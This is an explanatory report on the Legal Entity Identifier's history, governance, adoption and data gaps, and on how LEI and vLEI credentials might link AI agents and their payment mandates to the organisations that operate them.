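# The Legal Entity Identifier as a Precedent for Registries of AI Agents

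## What is the Legal Entity Identifier and how does it work?

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies one organisation, such as a company, an investment fund or a government body, and points to a free public record about it. Financial regulators created it after the 2008 financial crisis so they could tell who was trading with whom. It now comes up in debates about AI agents because anyone who deals with an agent similarly needs to know who is behind it and who answers for it if something goes wrong.

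An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as making payments or sending messages, with limited human supervision. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for what it does. An agent registry is a record, kept by a third party, that links each agent's code to its operator and to other facts about the agent. Some proposals would link an agent to its operator's LEI, while others would copy the LEI system to register the agents themselves.

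### The problem in 2008

When the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, its trading partners and their regulators needed to know how much each partner stood to lose. Lehman was a group of many separate companies, and a bank might have lent to one and held derivatives with another. Adding up those exposures required working out which database entries belonged to the same group, and there was no common way to do that. Neither firms nor regulators could accurately assess their exposures to troubled companies during the crisis, according to the US Office of Financial Research's *Milestone Reached for the Global Initiative to Establish a Legal Entity Identifier* (2012).

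The cause was simply that different databases recorded the same firm under different names. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, described the problem in the report that laid out the new system, *A Global Legal Entity Identifier for Financial Markets* (2012). One database might list J.P. Morgan as "JPM", another as "Morgan" and a third as "JP Morgan", and software would treat these as different firms. Banks coped by creating internal identifiers, as WatersTechnology's *Looking Back on Legal Entity Identification* recounts, and by spending heavily on cleaning their data. But one bank's identifiers were no use to another bank, or to a regulator trying to look across all of them.

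The industry had tried many times to fix this itself, and the FSB blamed two market failures for the lack of success. Each firm wanted its own scheme to become the standard, since that would cost it the least. And an identifier, like a telephone, is of little use to the first people who get one. So the FSB expected that regulators would have to require the code in at least some reports. That would solve both problems but create a new one, because a company that must have an LEI is a captive customer. Whoever supplies the code can overcharge, cut corners on data quality or use its privileged position to sell other services. Much of the LEI's governance is there to prevent this.

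### From the G20 mandate to GLEIF

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), the non-profit in Basel that now runs the system, traces the idea to the statistics department of the European Central Bank. According to GLEIF's *ISO 17442 The LEI Code Structure*, the bank's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, supported the idea in 2008 with the recent collapse of Lehman Brothers in mind. The leaders of the G20, the group of the largest economies, endorsed a global identifier at their Cannes summit in November 2011 and asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to recommend how to govern it.

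The FSB answered on 8 June 2012 with 15 principles and 35 recommendations, which the G20 leaders endorsed at Los Cabos the same month. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had published ISO 17442, the standard for the code itself, a few days earlier. The next step was a charter for the Regulatory Oversight Committee (ROC), the group of public authorities that would supervise the rest of the system. The FSB's *Implementing the Global Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) System* (2012), which sought approval from the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that November, explained that the committee had to exist before it could set up the foundation. Official pages date the ROC either to November 2012, the date of its charter, or to January 2013, when it first met in Toronto. WatersTechnology's *LEI Governance Body Established With US Treasury's Reed As Chair* reported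 that representatives of more than 50 countries attended that meeting.

GLEIF followed in June 2014 as a foundation under Swiss law. Codes were already in use by then. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission had wanted identifiers for its swap reports from mid-2012 and had arranged for interim ones, and the ROC endorsed the early issuers itself. GLEIF took over accrediting issuers on 7 October 2015. The FSB had hoped for a self-standing system by March 2013, so the project ran about two and a half years late despite the G20's support.

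### Who decides what

The ROC, at the top of the LEI system, has more than 65 member authorities and 19 observers. It tries to decide by consensus and votes only as a last resort. Its charter, as amended to cover other financial identifiers too (Regulatory Oversight Committee, 2020), gives it the power to review and approve all decisions on GLEIF's governance and strategy. The committee also oversees the standards for LEI data and LEI issuers, can demand independent audits, and can seek the removal of a GLEIF director for cause. It appointed GLEIF's first board. Only national laws and regulators, not the ROC, can require a company to get an LEI.

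GLEIF handles operations. It accredits the LEI issuers, monitors their work and the quality of their data, maintains the technical standards and publishes the combined database. The issuers, also known as Local Operating Units, take applications from companies, check them, assign codes and charge fees that they set themselves. They compete because a company can choose any issuer accredited for its country, and can later move to another and keep its code.

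The FSB preferred a federation to a simpler central registry, partly because of the political risk that a registry in one country might deny service to another. Local issuers also let each government choose whether to run its issuer as a public agency or leave the job to the market, and the people checking an application can read the local language and know the local company law. The FSB also wanted any issuer that lost contact with the rest of the network to be able to keep serving its domestic users.

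### Why the founders built it this way

The first design choice was self-registration, meaning that a company applies for its own code and its bank cannot do so unless the company asks it to. A coalition of trade associations had recommended this, according to WatersTechnology's *LEI*, and the FSB agreed. A company is the first to know when its own name or address changes. If banks registered their customers, two banks could easily register the same one, and duplicates would defeat the purpose of the code. The FSB also considered commercial firms that clean up company data. It found them useful but noted that they typically accept no liability for errors and do little to fix bad data at the source.

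The weakness, which the FSB admitted, is that a company needs some reason to keep its record accurate. The rule has also become less strict in practice. Another party can now register a company with that company's explicit permission. GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI)* (2024) also describes a newer arrangement in which banks and similar firms can act as "validation agents". They obtain and maintain LEIs for their clients, in most cases at their own expense, by reusing identity checks they already carry out.

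Fees should only recover costs because the customers are captive. The FSB wanted fees modest enough not to deter anyone, with one part for the issuer and a common part, charged per registration, for the central bodies. The charter binds GLEIF to cost recovery more firmly than it binds the issuers, for whom a parallel arrangement should hold "where possible". For example, the terms of one issuer, LSEG (2024), which owns the London Stock Exchange, require applicants to contribute to a GLEIF licence fee, which is the common part. Under the same terms, applicants paying by card for a single LEI are charged only after their information has passed validation.

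Open data rules also keep an issuer from turning a public mandate into a private data business. Anyone may search, download, copy and redistribute the LEI database free of charge, and no supplier may bundle the code with other services. Free access makes the code worth using even for people who have no duty to use it, which helps with the telephone problem.

Finally, the FSB asked for a "dumb" code, one with no built-in information about the entity. A code that included a company's country, for example, would become wrong if the company moved abroad. Anything that can change goes into the record instead, so the code never changes.

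### Inside the code

The Docs.rs software documentation for *codes_iso_17442* lists the LEI of the British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) as 5493000IBP32UQZ0KL24. Under the Regulatory Oversight Committee's division, it breaks down as follows.

| Characters | Function | BBC |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Prefix of the issuer that first assigned the code | 5493 |
| 5–6 | Reserved, set to zero | 00 |
| 7–18 | Part specific to the entity | 0IBP32UQZ0KL |
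| 19–20 | Check digits | 24 |

The prefix is a small exception to the rule that the code carries no meaning. It mainly prevents two issuers from assigning the same code by accident. It doesn't show who maintains the record today, since the company may have moved to another issuer, and in codes from before 30 November 2012 it doesn't identify the issuer at all.

The last two characters catch typing errors, by a method from another standard, ISO/IEC 7064, under the name MOD 97-10. First, replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. The BBC's code becomes

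5493000181125323026350202124.

The checker then divides the number by 97. A well-formed LEI leaves a remainder of 1, as this one does. To calculate the two check digits, the issuer puts 00 at the end of the converted string, divides by 97 and subtracts the remainder from 98. Here the remainder is 74, so the check digits are 98 − 74 = 24. Because remainders run from 0 to 96, the check digits always fall between 02 and 98, and a code ending in 00, 01 or 99 is invalid.

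If a clerk mistypes the UQ in the BBC's code as QU, the remainder becomes 20, and the software can reject the code without consulting any database. But anyone can invent a string that passes the test in a minute, so only the public record shows whether a code belongs to an organisation.

### One company's record, from application to retirement

Suppose a South African exporter wants to buy a currency derivative to protect itself against swings in the dollar. Its bank asks for an LEI, because South African rules from 2018 require derivatives providers to use LEIs when they report trades. The Financial Sector Conduct Authority's *Discussion Paper on the Implementation of Legal Entity Identifiers* (2018) gives the background. The exporter goes to Strate, a local issuer, supplies its official name, its legal and headquarters addresses and its business register number, and certifies that this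 information is correct.

Strate has to check each entry against a reliable source before publishing it, so companies don't receive a code immediately. The source is usually the official business register, but if that isn't sufficient, the issuer can use private legal documents. The finished record names the register and gives the company's number there, which makes the LEI database what the FSB called "a registry of registries". It shows readers where to find proof that a company exists, but doesn't create the company.

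Level 1 data record who is who, through names, addresses and register details. Level 2 data record who owns whom. The exporter must report its direct parent and its ultimate parent, both defined in accounting terms. The ultimate parent is the highest legal entity that prepares consolidated financial statements covering the exporter. The ROC chose accounting definitions because they apply to every kind of business, differ less between countries than they used to, and already get regular attention from auditors. But an individual who owns a company outright prepares no consolidated accounts, so Level 2 data will not show that person as its parent.

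A company can also decline to name its parents, for instance where the law forbids it or where disclosure would harm the company or the parent. This is a serious gap because the system's founders wanted to add up exposures across whole groups. In 2012 the FSB called ownership data essential for this and asked for proposals by the end of that year. The ROC published its policy in March 2016, and the system began to include the data in May 2017, nearly nine years after Lehman collapsed.

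Once Strate publishes the record, it appears in GLEIF's free index, which GLEIF updates daily. Anyone who spots a mistake can challenge the record, and the issuer must review it at no charge.

After that, the exporter has to renew its LEI every year. It confirms or corrects its data, the issuer validates them again, and someone pays another fee. If the exporter doesn't renew, the LEI lapses. The code still refers to the same company and the record stays public, but nobody checks it each year. A company with a lapsed LEI may still be in business and financially healthy, and have simply stopped paying. A lapse can still cause problems, because the Regulatory Oversight Committee treats only LEIs with the status "issued" or "pending transfer" as fit for regulatory reports, and the South African regulator warned of disruption to trading.

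An LEI is retired when the company it identifies no longer exists. If a rival buys the exporter and merges it into its own business, the record gets an expiry date, a reason and the buyer's LEI, and no other entity receives the old code. A company that has ceased to exist may not report the fact. By 2018 the ROC was consulting on other ways to learn of such events, including commercial data feeds on mergers.

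### Who can get one

Under the ISO standard, any party can get an LEI if it is legally or financially responsible for financial transactions or has the right to enter into contracts on its own account. This includes trusts, partnerships, investment funds, government bodies and international organisations as well as corporations. A company's foreign branches also qualify under certain conditions. No entity may have more than one LEI. Eligibility alone doesn't oblige an entity to hold one, and most legal duties to do so come from financial regulation.

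Individuals can be eligible for an LEI only when they act in a business capacity. The FSB's 2012 report excluded natural persons, and GLEIF answers "In principle, no" when asked whether individuals can get an LEI. But Regulation Tomorrow's *LEI ROC statement on eligibility of individuals acting in a business capacity* (2015) reported that on 30 September 2015 the ROC set out when such individuals are eligible. The next edition of the standard, ISO (2019), adopted this, and ISO (2020) names sole traders as an example. A self-employed electrician can therefore be eligible as a business, but not as a private citizen. GLEIF does offer individuals a credential under its verifiable LEI (vLEI), a cryptographic extension of the system, but this only proves someone's role in an organisation that already has an LEI.

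AI agents are not on the list, and software that can't itself make a contract or owe a debt doesn't meet the definition. An LEI can therefore identify an agent's operator, but not the agent. The operator must also be an organisation or a person in business, which excludes anyone who runs an agent for private purposes.

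## How widely has the LEI been adopted, and what has held it back?

About 3.1 million organisations had an LEI at the end of June 2026, but more than a third of those codes had lapsed. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) counts 3,106,013 "active" LEIs, which include lapsed codes but not retired ones. Only 1,926,977 of them, or 62%, were in good standing. The total is still growing steadily, with 355,000 new codes in 2025 and growth of 13.5%, according to GLEIF's chief executive (Kech, 2026).

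Three million LEIs is more than at least one early observer expected. Before the system existed, Thoresen, in *The VIP Treatment*, a column for WatersTechnology, wrote of "the 2 million or so entities" that would be subject to the new identifier. The number of codes in good standing is still just under 2 million. But Birch (2026), in *The Know-Your-Business Business*, compares the total with the 625 million businesses in Orbis, a commercial database owned by Moody's. That is about one business in 200, so most businesses that might run an AI agent have no LEI.

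Coverage is only slightly higher when sole traders are left out and LEIs are compared with the number of eligible corporations. On this basis, the Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019) estimated coverage at 2% to 7% in Canada, the EU and the United States, between 0.2% and 2% in a second group that included Japan and Australia, and below 0.1% in Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia and Turkey. The review was frank about these low figures, although it was not independent, because the FSB designed the LEI system.

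The same review found that the LEI covers a much larger share of financial value than of companies. In most member countries, LEIs identified the reporting party for close to 100% of derivatives traded outside exchanges, measured by value. Issuers with an LEI accounted for around 78% of outstanding debt and equity securities. In early loan data from nine EU countries, only 7% of borrowers had an LEI, but they owed 48% of the total.

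The distribution of LEIs by country has changed a lot since then. India now has the most, followed by the United States, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. The table compares the Financial Stability Board's figures for January 2019 with GLEIF's for mid-2026. The renewal rate is the share of LEIs due for renewal that holders renewed.

| Country | LEIs, 2019 | LEIs, 2026 | Renewal rate, 2019 | Renewal rate, 2026 |
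|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 20,000 | 369,000 | 93% | 78.5% |
| Germany | 114,000 | 236,000 | 76% | 74.4% |
| China | 2,000 | 101,000 | 57% | about 2% |
| Japan | 8,000 | 13,000 | 92% | 89.8% |

### Companies registered when the law made them

American rules on reporting swaps, a type of derivative, first drove adoption of the LEI. In July 2012 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) chose the market utility DTCC and the bank messaging network Swift to supply its interim identifier, as the Financial Stability Board noted at the time. DerivSource, a trade publication, later recalled "a very large concentration of registrations" just before the rules took effect.

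EU rules on derivatives reporting followed in January 2014. When the EU extended the LEI requirement in November 2017, LEIs replaced 9,362 bank codes, national codes and in-house client codes in those reports.

The best evidence comes from MiFID II, the EU's next set of rules, which took effect on 3 January 2018. Under these rules, an investment firm had to get a corporate client's LEI before providing any service that the firm would have to report to regulators. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) summarized this as "No LEI, no trade". Three months before the deadline, Markets Media's *LEIs May Be in Short Supply* (2017) described a London Stock Exchange survey in which only 40% to 60% of the counterparties that needed an LEI had one.

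As the deadline approached, issuers assigned 105,525 LEIs in October 2017, 118,195 in November and 163,059 in December, when the daily number peaked at over 10,000, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2018). The world total nearly doubled that year, to about 953,000. In the first quarter of 2018, after the deadline, GLEIF counted only 167,353 new LEIs.

On 20 December, two weeks before the deadline, ESMA (2017) announced a six-month grace period because it had learned that, despite the rush, some firms would not get LEIs from all their clients in time. Trading venues had the same trouble with issuers outside the EU. A broker could list a foreign company's shares on a German exchange without the company's consent, so the exchange might have no contract under which it could demand an LEI.

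During the MiFID II grace period, a firm could serve a client that had no LEI only after collecting the documents to apply for one on the client's behalf. A trading venue could report its own LEI in place of a non-EU issuer's. ESMA declined to extend these terms because LEI coverage had risen significantly (*MiFID II temporary period for LEIs to end in July 2018*, 2018).

The Financial Stability Board concluded that regulation, not voluntary programmes, had driven adoption. Of the 101 rules its members had published that mentioned the LEI, 49 required at least some companies to get one. The rest made it optional or applied only to companies that already had one. Countries with many rules also tend to have large financial markets, which would raise their number of LEIs anyway, but market size can't explain why registrations surged before one deadline and fell by more than half after it.

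India's LEI growth since 2019 also fits the pattern. Under Reserve Bank of India rules, large borrowers that fail to get an LEI on schedule face restrictions on bank credit. GLEIF (2024) linked a further stage of this policy to a rise in India's quarterly LEI growth from 9% to 12.1%.

### Payments and the new American rules

In 2019 the FSB judged that the LEI still had "far to go" to meet the G20's objective. Coverage was too low for companies to join simply because many others had. No member country planned to require an LEI from every eligible entity.

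Cross-border payments looked like a promising way to spread the LEI, because they could make the code useful to companies of all sizes. Banks screen payments against sanctions lists, and a customer whose name resembles a listed one may have its payment held up until someone checks. An LEI in the message would show which company it was. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) therefore committed to getting the LEI into payment messages, though as an option. In a survey of 21 financial institutions for the review, two-thirds had not started planning to use the LEI in areas such as interbank payments. The FSB returned to the matter in 2024 with recommendations that, as Birch explains, promote common data requirements for payment messages, including the LEI for companies. Member countries still have to turn these recommendations into rules.

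The United States has since moved part of the way towards a much broader mandate. On 10 June 2026, nine agencies finalised joint data standards under the Financial Data Transparency Act of 2022 that make the LEI the common identifier for legal entities (Orrick, 2026). Warms (2026), writing for GLEIF, says that federal agencies had been using more than 50 incompatible systems to identify entities. In 2019, only 330 of the 1,261 national banks and savings associations under one federal regulator had an LEI.

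The joint rule took effect on 1 October 2026 but does not by itself change any company's reporting. According to KPMG, each agency must first adopt the standards through its own rules or other action. The agencies may also tailor the standards or adopt different ones, according to Reg Report's *Rule finalizes data standards for information collected by agencies under 2022 law* (2026). Those later decisions will determine how many more American companies need an LEI.

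### The holder pays and others benefit

Regulators had to compel companies to get LEIs because the company pays for the code while others get most of the benefit. Suppose a small manufacturer hedges its currency risk once a year. At 2019 prices, it could pay about $65 for an LEI and $50 for each renewal. One American estimate put the paperwork at two hours. The LEI might save the manufacturer's bank up to half an hour looking up its details, and it gives the regulator cleaner data. In return, the manufacturer is allowed to make a trade that previously required no code.

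The savings across the industry are larger but go to the same people. The consultancy McKinsey and GLEIF estimated that investment banks could save over $150 million a year, before the cost of introducing the LEI. Citing a 2019 paper by Ka Kei Chan and Alistair Milne, the FSB contrasted this with bar codes, which manufacturers pay for willingly because shops won't stock their products without them.

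In May 2016 the three largest issuers charged $160 to $219 for a new LEI, and within three years prices had more than halved in many countries. Many participants at a Financial Stability Board (FSB) roundtable thought that small companies would eventually benefit, for example from fewer delayed payments. Thirteen national authorities told the FSB that cost was a barrier, and 10 said it wasn't.

Validation agents are banks that obtain LEIs for their clients and usually pay for them. They are a better answer because they shift the cost to a party that benefits. When the FSB suggested a larger role for banks in 2019, one roundtable participant warned that companies should still be responsible for keeping their data up to date.

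Any benefit from lower fees and validation agents is not yet visible in renewals. The overall renewal rate was about 70% from 2015 to early 2017, and by mid-2026 it was 57.1%.

### Why records go stale

A company that registers to meet a deadline often has little reason to renew. Many rules, including the EU's rules on investment firms' clients, require a financial firm to state its client's LEI but not to make sure that the client has renewed it. By contrast, companies that must report derivatives themselves have to keep their LEIs current, and ESMA told the FSB that under 1% of the codes in those reports had lapsed. British rules explicitly allow even the firm that submits a derivatives report to have a lapsed LEI, according to validation rules published by Mondaq.

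LEI Worldwide, a company that sells LEIs, calculated from GLEIF's data that 60% of American LEIs and 55% of British ones had lapsed by April 2026, compared with 22% in Germany and 15% in India. It attributes India's low rate to the Reserve Bank of India's rules, which tie the LEI to a company's continuing relationship with its bank. Price doesn't seem to be the whole explanation for lapses, since Chinese companies paid nothing for an LEI in 2019, but almost none of the Chinese LEIs due for renewal in 2026 were up to date.

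Outdated records can cause problems. If a company doesn't report a name change, an issuer might give it a second LEI by mistake. After a merger, users may not know which code survives. Even when someone challenges an error, the issuer generally can't correct it without the company's agreement.

GLEIF replies that the system at least shows when an issuer last verified each record, so users can judge how current it is. It also reports that public sources fully corroborate the basic details in 87.9% of records. Most authorities seemed unconcerned in 2019, when only 14% of those the Financial Stability Board questioned called lapsed codes an obstacle to adoption. That view is reasonable if the aim is to analyse past trades, since a lapsed code still refers to the same company, but it is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to do business with that company today. The problem has also grown,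 with the share of LEIs in good standing falling from 84% at the end of 2017 to 62% now, though a rush of new codes inflated the earlier figure.

### Gaps in the ownership data

Nearly every LEI holder has now answered the questions about its parents, but few have identified one. In GLEIF's figures for June 2026, 89% of holders reported having no direct parent under the accounting definition, 4% had a parent with an LEI, 4% had a parent without one, and 3% said the information was not public.

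Many of these companies are independent, but others have an owner that the definition misses. In 2019, 54% of Indian holders said individuals controlled them. In Spain, 84% had a controlling parent that didn't have to consolidate their accounts, which can happen with investment funds and government bodies. Confidentiality mattered more in the United States, where 22% of records lacked the parent's consent. The CFTC told the FSB that such opt-outs were the biggest obstacle to better ownership data and wanted the Regulatory Oversight Committee to allow fewer of them.

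Coverage was also incomplete among large financial groups, which matter most for the system's original purpose. All the banks that regulators class as globally systemically important had an LEI for their parent company, but most of their subsidiaries had none. A supervisor could therefore find the parent and still miss much of the group.

The data are improving. Issuers had fully corroborated 28% of reported links to direct parents at the end of 2017, and 51.2% by June 2026. One company can also register its whole group and keep the records current, as Citi, the American bank, does for about 700 of its entities. The Financial Stability Board recommended making such group reporting easier. It also suggested that other organisations could publish ownership data labelled with LEIs, so that issuers would not have to check it all themselves.

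### Rival identifiers

A company that trades only in its own country usually has a cheaper identifier already. Switzerland gives businesses a free number, and replacing it with the LEI would mean rewriting laws and rebuilding the systems that use the Swiss number. The US Federal Reserve has its own, more comprehensive code for financial institutions, so it asked for an LEI only from those that had one. Australia and Japan accepted certain other codes in derivatives reports. These alternatives give companies less reason to register, which keeps coverage low and makes regulators less willing to depend on the LEI.

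None of these alternatives does the same job as the LEI across borders. Birch notes that commercial codes such as the D-U-N-S number are proprietary and that a national number is unique only within its own country. Italy's central credit register, for example, identified Italian borrowers by tax code but foreign ones only by name and country, so "ABC S.A." and "ABC Société anonyme" could appear as two borrowers, each with part of the debt. Adding LEIs where they existed reduced such errors, and the register kept the Italian tax codes.

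GLEIF therefore connects the LEI to other identifiers. Each record includes a register number, and GLEIF also publishes links to codes for banks and securities. Asset Servicing Times' *GLEIF and LSEG complete entity identifier mapping* reports that in December 2026 the two organizations completed a certified mapping to PermID, the identifier in LSEG's own data products. Software can use these links to translate between codes, so nobody has to give one up. The links depend on accurate records, however, and in 2019 Italy, Spain and France complained that some issuers were not reporting register numbers correctly. A mapping also cannot help with a company that has no LEI.

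## How could the LEI tie an AI agent to the organisation behind it?

Anyone can copy an LEI from the public database. If an AI agent quotes the BBC's LEI to a supplier, the supplier can confirm that the BBC exists, but not that the BBC sent the agent. As Birch points out, an LEI is a reference to look up and proves nothing by itself, so the supplier also needs evidence that only the BBC could produce.

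GLEIF's answer is the verifiable LEI (vLEI), a set of cryptographic credentials that an organisation uses to prove its LEI and show who may act for it. ISO standardised it in 2024 as part 3 of ISO 17442. The holder of a vLEI credential signs messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who copies the credential cannot use it without the secret key.

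### From GLEIF down to a named person

GLEIF, the root of the system, approves organisations as qualified vLEI issuers, reviews them every year and gives each one a credential, according to its *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework Glossary* (2026). An organisation that already has an LEI applies to one of these issuers. The issuer checks that the LEI is in good standing, verifies the identity of the organisation's representatives and issues the organisation's credential. The identity check can include a live video meeting in which the representatives respond to a challenge message.

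The next credentials are for people. One type covers official roles, such as chief financial officer, and the other covers roles in a particular context, such as leading a project. The organisation's representatives instruct the issuer to create both types, though the organisation can also issue credentials for context-specific roles itself.

The chain of credentials relies on two technologies. KERI (Key Event Receipt Infrastructure) is a protocol in which the holder of an identifier keeps a signed log of every change to its keys, so others can tell which key is currently valid. ACDC (Authentic Chained Data Container) is a credential format that lets each credential link to the one that authorised it. To check a finance chief's credential, a bank follows these links back through the company and the issuer to GLEIF, verifying each signature and checking that nobody has revoked any of the credentials.

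A company would want to revoke a credential when, for example, its finance chief leaves. Credentials can also be revoked if the company's LEI loses its good standing. More than a third of LEIs have lapsed, so this rule could affect many companies, but it would also give them a stronger reason to renew their LEIs than most have today.

The vLEI has uses outside AI. GLEIF's *Expanding the verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem* (2025) describes officers signing sections of a company report, and business phone calls in which the person answering can verify the caller.

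### A mandate for the agent

The official vLEI chain ends with a person, so an agent needs one more link. GLEIF's September 2026 working paper, *Agentic AI in Payments*, proposes an Agent Mandate Credential, which an authorised person would issue to an agent. It would list the actions the agent may take, any transaction limits, the permitted counterparties, and the mandate's start and end dates. The agent would also get a cryptographic identifier derived from that person's own, which would tie the agent to the person from the start without treating it as an employee.

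In the paper's main example, a chief financial officer authorises a treasury agent to make currency transfers. Suppose the South African exporter's chief financial officer does this, with a limit of $500,000 per transfer until the end of the year.

1. The finance chief, who already has a credential for that role, issues the mandate.
2. The agent notices that the company has more dollars than it needs and prepares an instruction to convert $300,000 into rand.
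3. The agent sends the instruction to the payment provider, along with the exporter's credential, the finance chief's credential and the mandate.
4. The provider verifies the chain, confirms that the mandate is still in force and checks that the transfer is within its limits.
5. The provider makes the transfer, and a signed record of the agent's action goes into the audit trail.

If the agent asked to convert $600,000, the provider should refuse even though every signature was valid. The agent also never handles the exporter's banking password, which banks often forbid customers to share with third parties.

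The signed record would help in a dispute, but a court would still have to interpret it. In many jurisdictions a machine can't act as a legal agent for a business, and GLEIF accepts that courts may differ on whether a person's advance permission is enough.

### Why permission is not enough

A payment can be within the agent's mandate and still be wrong, for example if the recipient was added to a sanctions list after the finance chief signed the mandate. The working paper therefore separates the authority fixed in the credential from the rules that software called a policy engine checks at the moment of payment. It credits this distinction partly to Marija Vlajković of the World Bank. An officer's authority is fairly stable, but sanctions lists, budgets and the status of counterparties change constantly, so a company that wrote them into the credential would have to keep replacing it.

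The mandate's status can also change, as the agent uses up any total limit or the mandate ceases to be in force. A card network checks the available funds at each purchase, but open payment networks may have no single intermediary that tracks an agent's authority. If an agent with a monthly budget split its payments evenly among three providers, each might see only a third of the spending.

GLEIF lists five candidates to run the policy engine: the company's bank, the payment network, an identity provider such as GLEIF, a payments start-up, or the company itself. Banks already screen for sanctions but have been slow to build systems for agents, and small companies would struggle to run their own engine. The paper doesn't recommend any one of the five. A mandate is of limited use until someone runs the engine, because the credential alone can't stop a payment.

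### GLEIF's case against new identities for AI

The working paper recommends that standards bodies focus on tying agents to existing organisational identities instead of creating new AI-specific ones. An agent combines models, tools, data and instructions, any of which may change, and it may use other agents as components. Agreeing on what counts as the same agent over time could take the industry years. A company that receives a payment instruction more urgently needs to know who authorised it and within what limits.

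This is a sensible order of priorities, but it doesn't remove the need to tell agents apart. If a bank runs 10,000 agents and one misbehaves, the bank's LEI shows who is responsible but not which agent to stop. GLEIF's proposal therefore includes an Agent Mandate Credential, which gives each agent a cryptographic identifier. These identifiers come from the operator, not from a separate worldwide scheme.

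GLEIF also has an interest in the outcome, because it runs the system it recommends. Its share of LEI fees was $18.6 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. GLEIF is a non-profit and made a small loss, so profit is an unlikely motive, but wider use of the LEI would still bring it more income and influence. Staff of Curvy Protocol and Terminal 3 also contributed to the paper, which presents both companies' products as examples.

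According to its disclaimer, the paper doesn't represent the official position of GLEIF, its management or the Regulatory Oversight Committee. But GLEIF's chief executive made a similar argument in *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026). Kech wrote that research on identifying the AI models inside agents is promising but not yet in production, and that companies should therefore put the organisational layer in place now.

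### The LEI in a protocol for agents

Chris Hood of the company Nomotic has proposed an Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP), which sets rules for the requests that agents send. *AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)* (Hood, 2026) specifies in detail how the protocol would use the LEI.

Each agent would have a signed identity document containing its own identifier and an "owner_id" field, which may hold "lei:" followed by the LEI of the agent's operator. The agent's requests carry only its identifier, which the recipient uses to find the document. The recipient can then rely on one of three levels of checking and must state which it used.

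| Level | What it shows | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's own customer checks | The recipient has already vetted the organisation | The recipient treats the agent like any unknown party |
| LEI in the identity document | Whoever issued the document named this organisation as the owner, and the organisation is in GLEIF's database | Invalid, including when the LEI has lapsed |
| vLEI credentials | The organisation has a credential tied to this agent, and role credentials can show who authorised it | Invalid |

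The middle level is cheap but gives weak evidence of who owns the agent. A dishonest issuer of identity documents could enter a famous bank's LEI as the owner, and a lookup at GLEIF would only confirm that the bank exists. So the recipient has to either trust the issuer or move up to the vLEI.

If GLEIF's database is unreachable, the result is "indeterminate", and the recipient may not relabel it as valid. The recipient can still deal with the agent using a saved copy of the LEI record, but it must record that it did so. The copy must be no older than a limit the recipient set in advance. An attacker who blocks access to GLEIF therefore gains only what the recipient's fallback rule allows. Hood is stricter about the vLEI, requiring the recipient to make a new revocation check every time.

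The draft doesn't yet fit GLEIF's rules exactly. It uses an existing type of vLEI, the Authorization credential, to approve individual agents. GLEIF defines that credential more narrowly, as a way to instruct an issuer or a company's representatives to issue or revoke role credentials. Hood has invited comments from GLEIF and offered to revise the draft if it conflicts with GLEIF's rules.

The draft has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards. Version 01, dated 30 October 2026, is an individual submission that none of the IETF's publication streams has taken up. It expires on 3 May 2027 unless Hood renews or replaces it.

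### Who could use it today

Most businesses couldn't use any of this yet, since only about one in 200 has an LEI. Those that do would also need a vLEI, which few issuers offer. In November 2025, GLEIF counted eight qualified vLEI issuers, six of them in Asia, and 17 organisations in the pipeline. GLEIF's *Get a vLEI* now lists nine issuers, only one more than a year ago, and each sets its own fees.

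GLEIF reports the number of LEIs every quarter, but there appears to be no published count of vLEIs. There also appears to be no public report of a live pilot in which an agent makes payments under a vLEI mandate. The working paper describes two pilots, one for paying suppliers and the other for buying data for background checks on companies, but both are only concepts. Agent-Anchor, which lets customers verify the company behind a voice or chat agent, was a runner-up in its category at GLEIF's December 2025 hackathon, and Kech calls it a prototype.

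Card networks are further ahead than the vLEI. According to GLEIF, Visa and Mastercard have been processing payments by agents under their own schemes since December 2025. The vLEI could have the advantage of working across networks, but only if payment providers have a standard way to receive and check the credentials. No such standard exists yet, and the working paper says the model can't scale without one, which is a difficulty the LEI also faced.

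Other credentials might cover businesses that have no LEI. Birch describes the European Commission's proposed business wallets, which would hold tax references and VAT numbers as well as LEIs. Businesses wouldn't have to use a wallet, but public bodies would have 24 months to start accepting them. An agent's mandate could link to one of these other credentials instead, but it would lose the LEI's worldwide reach.

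Private individuals are a harder case, because someone whose agent buys groceries can't get an LEI for that purpose. The company that provides the agent could have one, but its LEI wouldn't show which customer approved the purchase. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general approach in which a person can sign a credential for an agent directly or build on an existing login service. A system for all agents would need something like this alongside the LEI.

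### Shell companies with valid credentials

A fraudster can also set up a real company. Birch breaks an agent's authority into three claims: that a legal entity exists, that a properly appointed person may act for it, and that this person authorised the agent to do a task within certain limits. If the entity is a shell company that exists only on paper, the agent's credential is "just a well-signed statement about nobody". The fraudster's agent would have credentials as convincing as those of a large company's treasurer, and it could cheat thousands of counterparties before anyone noticed.

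This objection is right about what the LEI proves. A properly registered shell company passes an LEI issuer's checks, and its ownership data won't name any individual owner. Hood goes too far in writing that a vLEI proves an institution is a regulated legal entity, because sole traders and ordinary companies outside finance can also hold LEIs.

But the vLEI would still stop the fraudster from posing as a well-known bank, a different and probably easier fraud. To deal with shell companies, Birch wants to combine the vLEI with checks on directors, such as those done by Companies House, the British business register. A verified director would issue the role credentials, so there would at least be a real person to pursue. A recipient would still have to decide whether to trust that person and company.

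### The cost of checking for revocation

Suppose the exporter's finance chief revokes the agent's mandate at 10:00. If the payment provider downloads the list of revocations once an hour, the agent might keep moving money until 11:00. Checking for revocations before every payment would prevent this, but it takes much longer.

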